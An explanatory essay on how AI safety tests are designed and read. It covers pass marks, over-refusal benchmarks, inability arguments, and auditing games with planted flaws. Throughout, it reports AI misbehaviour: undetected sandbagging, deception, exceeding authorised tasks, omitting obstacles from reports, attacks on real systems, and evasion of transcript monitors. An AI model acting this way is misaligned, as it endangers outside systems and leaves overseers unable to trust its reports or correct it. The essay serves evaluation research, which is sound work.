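A benchmark of 1,000 questions might have an answer key that is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly would then score 95% and fail if the pass mark is 97%, so passing is not necessary for perfect accuracy. Passing even rules out perfect accuracy, because a model can reach 97% only by giving the key's wrong answer to at least 20 of those 50 questions, which it might do if it saw the key during training.

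More generally, suppose the property is "answers at least a share *q* of the questions correctly", and the answer key marks correct answers wrong on a share *e* of the questions. A model with the property can then score as low as *q* − *e*. If *q* is 99% and *e* is 5%, passing is necessary for the property only if the pass mark is 94% or lower.

The pass mark must also allow for random errors by the grader. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, a model that gives 520 good answers will score 494 on average, and a pass mark of 494 would fail it almost half the time. To fail such a model less than once in 100 tests, the designer has to lower the pass mark to about 482, or 92.7%. A lower mark also lets more unsafe models through, so it is better to correct the grader.

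OpenAI stopped using one of its tests of AI self-improvement, OPQA, after a review found that some of its problems had no solution under the test conditions. It also believes that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, is nearing a "noise ceiling" for leading models. On one version of HealthBench, five models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra scored between 95.1 and 95.6. The missing points could come from scoring errors or from real faults that all five models share, and only a review of the failed items can show which.

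Faulty items have the opposite effect on tests of dangerous capabilities, because they make a model look less able and therefore safer. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41, on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which OpenAI counts as below its indicative threshold for a "High" capability. If four of the 41 bugs were impossible to find from the material provided, the model's score on the rest would be 32 out of 37, or 86%. Nothing suggests that this test has such a fault, but OPQA, a test from the same group, did have one.

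### Passing by refusing everything

XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, detects models that get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). A model that refuses everything passes all the unsafe prompts but fails all the harmless ones, and a model that answers everything does the reverse.

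The results on harmless and unsafe prompts should stay separate. If they are combined, a model that refuses everything scores 44% on XSTest and one that answers everything scores 56%. The second score is higher only because XSTest has more harmless prompts than unsafe ones.

OpenAI publishes both kinds of score for biology. In the table below, a higher score is better on every row.

| Requests about biology | What earns a high score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
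|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Answering safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Answering safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | Not refusing | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but handled dangerous ones slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra then did much better on dangerous requests, but its rate of refusing harmless ones doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Someone who saw only the first two rows would not know that the more cautious model also refused more harmless requests. Since it refused only about one more harmless request in a hundred, most of its improvement on severe requests must come from better judgement rather than indiscriminate refusal.

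A model must also pass the test on harmless requests to have the property "refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones". It doesn't need to pass to have the property "never gives instructions for a biological weapon", because a model that refuses everything has that property. For some properties, refusing is the dangerous response, as when a suicidal user asks for a helpline.

### Ruling out a harm through a missing step

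Evaluators of dangerous capabilities apply the idea of necessity to the harm instead of to safety. They ask what a harmful act would require, then look for a required step that the model can't do. If every route to a harm includes step *S*, then

P(harm) ≤ P(*S*)

because the harm never happens without *S*. Suppose every way of taking over a certain network requires an administrator's password, and a model fails to obtain one in 150 independent trials. By the rule of three, its chance of getting the password on one attempt is at most 2%, with 95% confidence. Its chance of taking over the network on one attempt is then also at most 2%, however good it is at the other steps.

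This bound covers one attempt. A model with a 2% chance of succeeding per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the result is much less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying.

Now suppose someone notices a second route, which exploits a flaw in the network's server software and requires no password. If tests put the model's chance of exploiting the flaw at no more than 10%, the bound for the whole attack rises to 2% + 10% = 12%. If nobody has tested the second route, its bound is 100%, and so is the bound for the attack. The password test was accurate, but it no longer limits the risk. In general,

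P(harm) ≤ the sum, over all routes, of the chance of the hardest step on each route

The argument therefore depends on a complete list of routes, which is hard to get when attackers have reason to invent new ones. The statistical uncertainty also adds up. If two limits each hold with 95% confidence, both hold with only 90% confidence.

People can supply a missing step as well. A novice is unlikely to create a new pathogen with a model that can't design one, but an expert who already has a design may only want help with the laboratory work. While preparing for more capable models, OpenAI and outside biologists identified creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation as the bottlenecks to test. OpenAI also considers how the bottlenecks differ between lone attackers, organised groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents.

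### When to trust a model's failure

A model's failure at a step supports an inability argument only if the test brought out the model's full ability. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited far more software flaws once researchers gave it better tools. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and evaluators have to put at least as much effort into it as a serious attacker would.

Evan Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, gives stronger evidence than prompting about whether a model can do a task. If the model still fails after this training, it probably lacks the ability, unless it deliberately interfered with the training. Interfering takes much more skill than giving a bad answer.

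Later experiments support fine-tuning, especially when good demonstrations are available. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of a task was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password, and training on one task sometimes unlocked others. When they had no demonstrations but could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too. But they warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which human experts can't provide for tasks beyond their own ability.

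In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the performance of models built to underperform. The training also improved some models that weren't built to underperform, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator arguing that a model can't do something should use the higher score in either case.

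Concern is growing that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being noticed. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being detected by monitors of its written reasoning. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model was already doing this on safety tasks. The experiment doesn't show that the model sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that failing to detect sandbagging is weak evidence that none occurred.

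GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show how hard such cases are to settle. Mowshowitz reports that it scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's less advanced biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed. Another possible explanation is that the two evaluators tested different skills. OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests, which could have lowered its scores if it refused some of the questions. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the tasks with the lower scores would help to distinguish between these explanations.

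The test must also be no harder than the real task. A practice network with every security update installed is harder to enter than a company where staff reuse passwords, so a model that fails on the first might succeed on the second. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges. The model solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with extra protections against intrusion. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, the model broke into a hardened browser, and into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened" or given the model different amounts of help. Either way, someone who had only Irregular's result could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to carry out such attacks.

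Finally, the result needs a margin, because users will find better tools and prompts after release. If every four months these double a model's odds of completing a step, a 2% chance becomes 14% within a year. If 10% is unacceptable, then 2% is not low enough to go a year without another test.

### Why a high capability score doesn't prove danger

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the reasoning behind many releases as safety through incompetence. The argument was that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help to build a biological weapon. By September 2024, though, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% of human experts with internet access, so quiz results could no longer rule out this harm. A good score still doesn't show that a model would make anyone dangerous,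 because knowing biology is at most one requirement for building a weapon.

The best experimental evidence on this point is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The models had strong results on biology benchmarks but made no measurable difference to the main outcome.

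The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that a high benchmark score is not sufficient for a large benefit to novices, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. It doesn't cover experts or the much stronger models released since.

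A high score can also overstate ability if the model saw the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about such contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results were better evidence of danger than the perfect score, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

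### How inability arguments expire

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In early 2026 it reported that, with the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed had risen from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). The best single run reached 22 steps. An evaluator could have argued that no tested model would take over a network like this one, because none completed the later steps.

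That argument failed within weeks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The result shows that the sequence of steps isn't too long for a model, but it doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company, because the practice network had no defenders who would notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also found that using ten times the computing budget improved results by up to 59%, so a test on a small budget would have understated what an attacker with a larger one could get from the same model.

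Companies build inability arguments into their release policies by setting capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards at the higher level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Evaluators have to rule out both abilities to place a model below Critical, so showing that it lacks one is necessary but not sufficient.

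For GPT-6 Astra, the argument failed before anyone had shown that the model met either condition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). After further tests, including the attacks on the browser and the operating system, it announced on 1 September that the model was its first to reach the Critical level.

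In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's score on the debugging test was below the threshold for High in self-improvement. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it judged to have reached that level. Testing each new model would have caught the change, but a company that relied on the previous model's result would have been wrong within 11 weeks.

A model that can cause a harm may still be safe to use, because it may refuse to or safeguards may stop it. If it succeeds on a dangerous capability test, the company can no longer claim that it is unable to cause the harm, and has to support a different claim. Lawrence Chan of METR, an evaluation group, told Transformer that the claim would change from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to one that it can't do them while closely monitored. OpenAI made this kind of case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, relying on monitoring, limited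 access and better refusals. The model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would be far too low by itself against an attacker who can try repeatedly, so the case depends on the other safeguards working when refusals fail.

### The fail that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

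The model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that stops at every obstacle never exceeds its authority but finishes little, while a persistent one finishes more but may work around a restriction. This trade-off resembles the one between harmful and harmless requests, and a test of only restraint or only persistence would reward an extreme.

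OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs on one test, so its standard for release must allow some failures. The test setting may have exaggerated the problem, but if it distorted both models' results by about the same amount, the newer model was still worse.

A fail can also justify stopping a release without proving that the model is unsafe. Suppose Kaur's cautious regulator, who requires the odds that a model is unsafe to be no higher than 1 to 100, starts from odds of 1 to 200. A fail that multiplies those odds by 12 raises them to 6 to 100. The regulator should then hold the model back, even though it is still about 94% likely to be safe.

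OpenAI's later releases make it harder to tell what standard a model must meet. On 26 October it published a safety report for a similarly named model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that covers several of the same alignment tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, after OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems without internet access. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model's fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have given more weight to staying within authorisation, but outsiders cannot tell without the pass marks and both models' scores.

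## Measuring whether a test would catch an unsafe model

To judge how strongly a pass suggests that a model is safe, developers need to know the test's detection rate, meaning the share of unsafe models it would catch. They can't learn this rate by collecting more passes. Similarly, if an airport's guards found no weapons last year, perhaps no passengers were armed, or perhaps the guards missed every weapon. The airport can measure how often its guards catch weapons by sending inspectors through with dummy ones.

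AI developers can check whether a test would catch an unsafe model by using positive controls, which are models with a known flaw. They train the flaw into a model, give it to testers who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the testers find it. They should also include some models without a planted flaw, to measure the false alarm rate.

### What ten finds out of ten prove

Suppose testers find all *n* planted flaws. If their true detection rate is *d*, the chance of this is *d*ⁿ. As with clean runs, setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% bound, this time a lower one:

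*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If testers find ten flaws out of ten, the bound is 74%, so they could still be missing about one flaw in four. The table gives the bound for other results, calculated with the full binomial formula where testers missed any flaws.

| Planted flaws found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
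| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

If false alarms are negligible, someone who relies on the bound for finding ten out of ten planted flaws can assume that a pass cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about fourfold. Kaur's cautious regulator, who wants a hundredfold cut, would need testers to find 299 out of 299.

These bounds are calculated as if the planted flaws were a random sample of the flaws that unsafe models might have. Nobody can draw such a sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

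### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind, called an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. All four teams studied the same model, so the result is evidence of how often a team would find this flaw, but very little evidence of how many other flaws a team would find.

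Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The target models were easier to make than the one in Marks's game, because they were copies of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions to behave oddly. One of the three behaviours the auditor missed was quietly doing poor work on research tasks, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill.

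Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person working with an automated auditor. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, the automated agents missed subtle sabotage when working alone, and a person had to read the transcripts.

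Five models are too few to estimate the auditors' accuracy precisely. The auditors caught all three saboteurs, which shows with 95% confidence only that their detection rate is above 37%. They raised no false alarms on the two benign models, which shows with the same confidence only that their false alarm rate is below 78%. A test within those bounds could flag benign models more often than saboteurs. The auditors were probably much better than that, because they could read what the saboteurs did, which the counts don't capture.

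Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a game on sandbagging with five models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025*, some of the models deliberately underperformed, while the benign ones had "distractor" behaviours. Other exercises could copy these distractors, which prevented auditors from succeeding by flagging any model that seemed strange. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify the sandbaggers.

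### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by penalising confessions or, in a weaker method, by only supplying examples of answers that revealed nothing. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

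The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, then submitted ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many fragments of text, which the target continued without the usual chat format.

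How the flaw got into the model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the agent's success rate on this second group, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like the models companies will need to audit, so they advise testing auditors on many kinds of model.

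Some tools changed which flaws the agent found. When it could read summaries of conversations generated by Anthropic's Petri tool, it caught models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but caught models that withhold information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many of their questions followed up suspicions taken from Petri. The agent also misread good evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation, and although the summaries plainly described this, the agent reported sycophancy.

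Success was easier because the agent could make ten guesses and knew that each model had a planted behaviour. A more capable auditor might still have done better. All 56 models have a flaw, so AuditBench can't measure false alarms.

The test also covers only 14 behaviours, although the agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools. Those attempts give a good estimate of how often the agent finds these 14 behaviours. For other behaviours, the sample size is closer to 14, so even an agent that found all 14 every time would have a lower bound of only 81% on its detection rate.

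### A saboteur that the audit missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with the company's case for using Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an alignment audit by Anthropic failed to detect a model the company had trained to put bugs in code. The model did this only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, where an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Anthropic had not trained the model to deny the behaviour, but a test that starts each session afresh cannot reveal a flaw that depends on earlier sessions.

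The report adds that auditing had succeeded in every earlier exercise. Those successes include the automated auditor's 7 out of 10 and an audit of four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become misaligned through realistic training. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than matching models without that training. A quick manual review then found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four, and milder problems in all four comparison models. A company auditing a new model has no such comparison models, so it would have to decide from the transcripts alone which problems were serious.

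Anthropic gives two reasons why missing the saboteur is less alarming than it sounds. First, its monitoring of models in use caught the bugs, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create the flaw. Second, its staff don't currently use models in the way that triggers the behaviour, so a real model with the same flaw would do no harm until they adopted a new tool. The second reason is a fair argument about present harm, but it means the audit's result can stop applying when the company changes how it uses the model, even if the model stays the same.

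Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. It relied mainly on evidence from real use inside the company, on tests suggesting that Mythos Preview was bad at acting covertly, and on earlier models, none of which had shown signs of pursuing hidden goals. The record of earlier models justifies starting with a low probability that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. If that probability is 2% and the audit raises false alarms on 5% of safe models, a pass reduces it to about 0.6% when the detection rate is 74%, and to about 1.3% when the rate is 37%. A reader could therefore doubt most of what Anthropic claims for its audits and still accept that the risk is low.

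But the starting odds also depend on detection. If nobody would have noticed a hidden goal in the earlier models, their clean record is weak evidence that they had none. Anthropic argues that those models weren't capable of hiding such a goal across so much use. That is plausible, but other kinds of warning signs have gone unnoticed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic found the transcripts only in August. It saw no sign that the model had goals beyond its task, so the incident doesn't contradict the April report. But it shows that seven months without a recorded incident can mean that nobody checked the relevant transcripts.

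By then Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural flaw could be spread more widely. Testers in a game also know there is a flaw to look for. Anthropic's earlier positive controls all used models weaker than Mythos Preview, which might conceal a flaw better.

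Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues worked to make theirs hard to discover, and the memory-file saboteur's designers chose a behaviour they expected audits to miss. A natural flaw that nothing has made harder to detect may show up in the first relevant conversation.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are the best available comparison, because auditors had examined the models before release without knowing what would go wrong. In four cases between January and July 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that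 the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Earlier safety reports had described milder versions of both faults, but the company says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" how severe they were.

When Anthropic later built an exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the internet was real, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Ten runs of that exercise before release would almost certainly have exposed the flaw, but the auditors had never tried anything like it. Planted-flaw exercises measure how well testers find a flaw in the situations they think to test, but are much weaker evidence of whether testers will think of the right situation.

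Suppose a quarter of naturally unsafe models have a kind of flaw that nobody has planted, and the test catches none of these models. If the test finds all ten planted flaws, that result might support a detection rate of at least 74% for the familiar kinds. For all unsafe models, the lower bound would be only 56%, because the 74% applies to just three quarters of them.

Anthropic's automated monitors, which read transcripts of models at work, can detect some kinds of misbehaviour much more reliably than others. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to get past them. One monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks that a language model had devised, but almost none that used the best strategy a person had found. A monitor of written reasoning flagged all three of Treutlein's saboteurs. A newer monitor of the same general type would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led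 it to treat nothing in the exercise as real.

Developers can use each natural failure they discover as another positive control. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding four out of four supports a detection rate of at least 47%, so there are unlikely to be many undiscovered cases, but there could be a few. Anthropic has also added tests for the behaviours in these incidents, and expects that its tests still have other gaps.

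### A weaker check when there are no labelled data

Many organisations can't run exercises like these. A Norwegian government agency that wants to compare two models may not even have a Norwegian safety benchmark with expert-labelled answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for such cases. In the paper's system, one language model (the auditor) plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model (the judge) grades how safely the tested model behaved. The check has three parts.

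First, the scores must distinguish a safe model from a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. The copy is a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, but it doesn't try to conceal its behavior. Gautam and colleagues ran eight Norwegian scenarios on models of three sizes. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the safe model outscored a randomly chosen run of its altered copy 89% to 100% of the time.

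Second, the scores must depend more on the model under test than on the choice of auditor or judge. Gautam and colleagues measured the influence of each as a share of the variation left after accounting for the other two, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The shares were 52% for the model under test, 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. After they added a leading commercial model as an auditor and judge, the shares were about 46%, 39% and 18%. The choice of auditor then mattered nearly as much as the model under test, so an agency shouldn't compare scores from different auditors.

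Third, the scores must be stable when someone repeats the test. For safe models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and the average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. The second figure understates the error because the ten-run average includes those nine runs. If single runs vary this much and are independent, a fresh average of ten would typically be almost 3 points away from the true value. The error in the difference between two models would then be about 4 points, which is close to the smallest difference that Gautam and colleagues want to interpret, 5 points.

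The choice of judge needs a separate check. The smallest judge gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the conversations that the commercial model rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges. An agency using the smallest judge could rank its candidates correctly and still miss or underrate nearly half of their serious failures.

Gautam and colleagues say that passing all three parts doesn't prove that the scores reflect safety in real use. It shows only that the scores respond to how the tested model behaves, which is necessary for using them to compare models. The altered copies differ from the originals in a large and obvious way, so a test that can tell them apart may still miss smaller differences that matter. The memory-file saboteur could get an excellent score by refusing every dangerous request in the eight scenarios.

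## How designers keep a pass from counting as proof of safety

Even when designers know roughly which flaws their test can catch, they have to keep readers from concluding more than the test shows. They do most of this before running the test, when nobody has a result to defend.

Suppose a company sells an AI homework assistant to schools and wants to show that it won't teach pupils to make explosives. The company builds a refusal benchmark with 1,000 harmful requests and 500 harmless chemistry questions, and hopes to announce afterwards that "the model is safe".

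### Writing the claim first

A test can support a claim only if the claim specifies a system, a use and a threat. The system here is the assistant as schools receive it: one version of the model, with the company's instructions and a filter that blocks some answers. Small changes to a system can matter a lot. When Cisco, which sells security products for AI, attacked the model Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages, the attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43.47% of the time with it on.

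The company expects pupils to use the model by typing questions in English. The threat it considers is a pupil who asks for something dangerous openly or disguises the request with wording copied from the internet. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking whether a user's expertise affects what they can do with a model. A chemistry graduate might get dangerous help from hints that would be useless to a 14-year-old, so the company limits its safety claim to pupils.

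The company also has to define a failure. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for grant applicants, asks designers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. The homework assistant fails if it gives an answer that a pupil could follow to make an explosive, but not if it only explains why fertiliser can explode.

### Naming the assumptions

Four assumptions connect a good score to the claim about pupils:

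- The graders recognise usable instructions when they see them.
- The test requests resemble what pupils would send.
- The assistant treats a test request as it would treat a pupil's.
- The company doesn't change the assistant after the test.

Writing these assumptions down lets the company look for evidence on each one. It can have two chemists grade the same answers separately, compare its test requests with messages from a trial in one school, and repeat the test after every update. The third assumption is the hardest to check, because the assistant may recognise a test without mentioning it.

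Salaudeen and colleagues would also ask whether the argument depends on something nobody can observe. If the company argued that the assistant cares about children and so won't explain how to buy drugs either, a score on explosives would be very little evidence for that argument.

### Fixing the pass mark and the meaning of a fail

The company decides not to release an assistant that gives usable instructions in response to 0.5% or more of these requests. It sets the pass mark at no more than one failure in 1,000 requests. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass 91% of the time. The company can calculate both figures before the test and decide whether to accept wrongly failing 9% of assistants with the lower rate.

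The developer also decides in advance that if two or more answers are harmful, it will delay the release, repair the assistant and test it again on new requests. The developer must also report how many attempts it made, because an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% has an 18.5% chance of passing this test at least once in five attempts, even without repairs.

Without a pass mark, a company can decide that almost any result is good enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that the work of teams who used the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what number would have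 changed it.

### Keeping test items out of training

If the assistant fails on five of the 1,000 requests and engineers train it to refuse those five, a perfect score on the same test will be weak evidence that the assistant is safe. The company therefore writes 5,000 requests, draws 1,000 at random for the first test, and keeps the rest where the engineers can't see them.

Public test items can also end up in training data by accident. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites research in which models scored higher on public benchmarks than on new items that other people had written to match. But outsiders can't check hidden items for mistakes. One compromise is to publish a sample and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

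### Reporting the strongest claim the result supports

The assistant gives usable instructions once in 1,000 requests, so it passes. With that one failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.47%. It also refuses 12 of the 500 harmless questions. The company then reviews the claims it wants to make.

| Claim | Why the result doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| The model is safe. | The test covered one kind of harm. The assistant could still mislead pupils or leak their data. |
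| The model refuses dangerous requests. | All the harmful requests concerned explosives, and the filter may have blocked answers that the model was willing to give. |
| The assistant never explains how to make explosives. | It did so once. |
| A pupil who wants instructions has less than a 0.5% chance of getting them. | A pupil can try again. At 0.47% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed 4.6% of the time. |

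The company can defend this claim instead: "In October 2026, the assistant we sell to schools gave usable instructions in reply to one of 1,000 English requests for help with explosives. We drew the requests at random from a set kept out of training and sent each one once. If our graders missed no harmful answers, the assistant's failure rate on such requests is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence." If the graders miss one harmful answer in ten, the bound rises to about 0.53%, and the company can no longer claim that the failure rate is below its limit.

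To extend that sentence to other harms or to longer conversations, the company needs different tests.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares this discipline to the journal clubs where young scientists learn to criticise papers by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. For the homework assistant, that includes the definition of a failure, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the filter's settings.

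Anthropic's Siren test, for example, supports the limited claim that newer Claude models misbehave less than older ones under the same conditions. The company gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened test environments, with useful material placed outside the permitted area. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use, and the models ran without the released products' safeguards.

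### What the review of 210 benchmarks recommends

Few benchmark designers limit their claims this carefully. In a review first published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Most (143) test isolated messages, and 166 report mainly or only pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

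The review makes ten recommendations. To improve coverage, designers should list a benchmark's blind spots, search for failures that nobody predicted, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. They should also give failure rates that account for how common each kind of request is, justify any severity scale, and state uncertainty honestly. To connect the score to the real world, they should define what they measure, record exact versions of models and graders, draw on real conversations, and revise the test with the people it is meant to protect.

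Yu and colleagues illustrate the advice about common and rare requests with a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using real conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The last column below follows from the formula and their inputs.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
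|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
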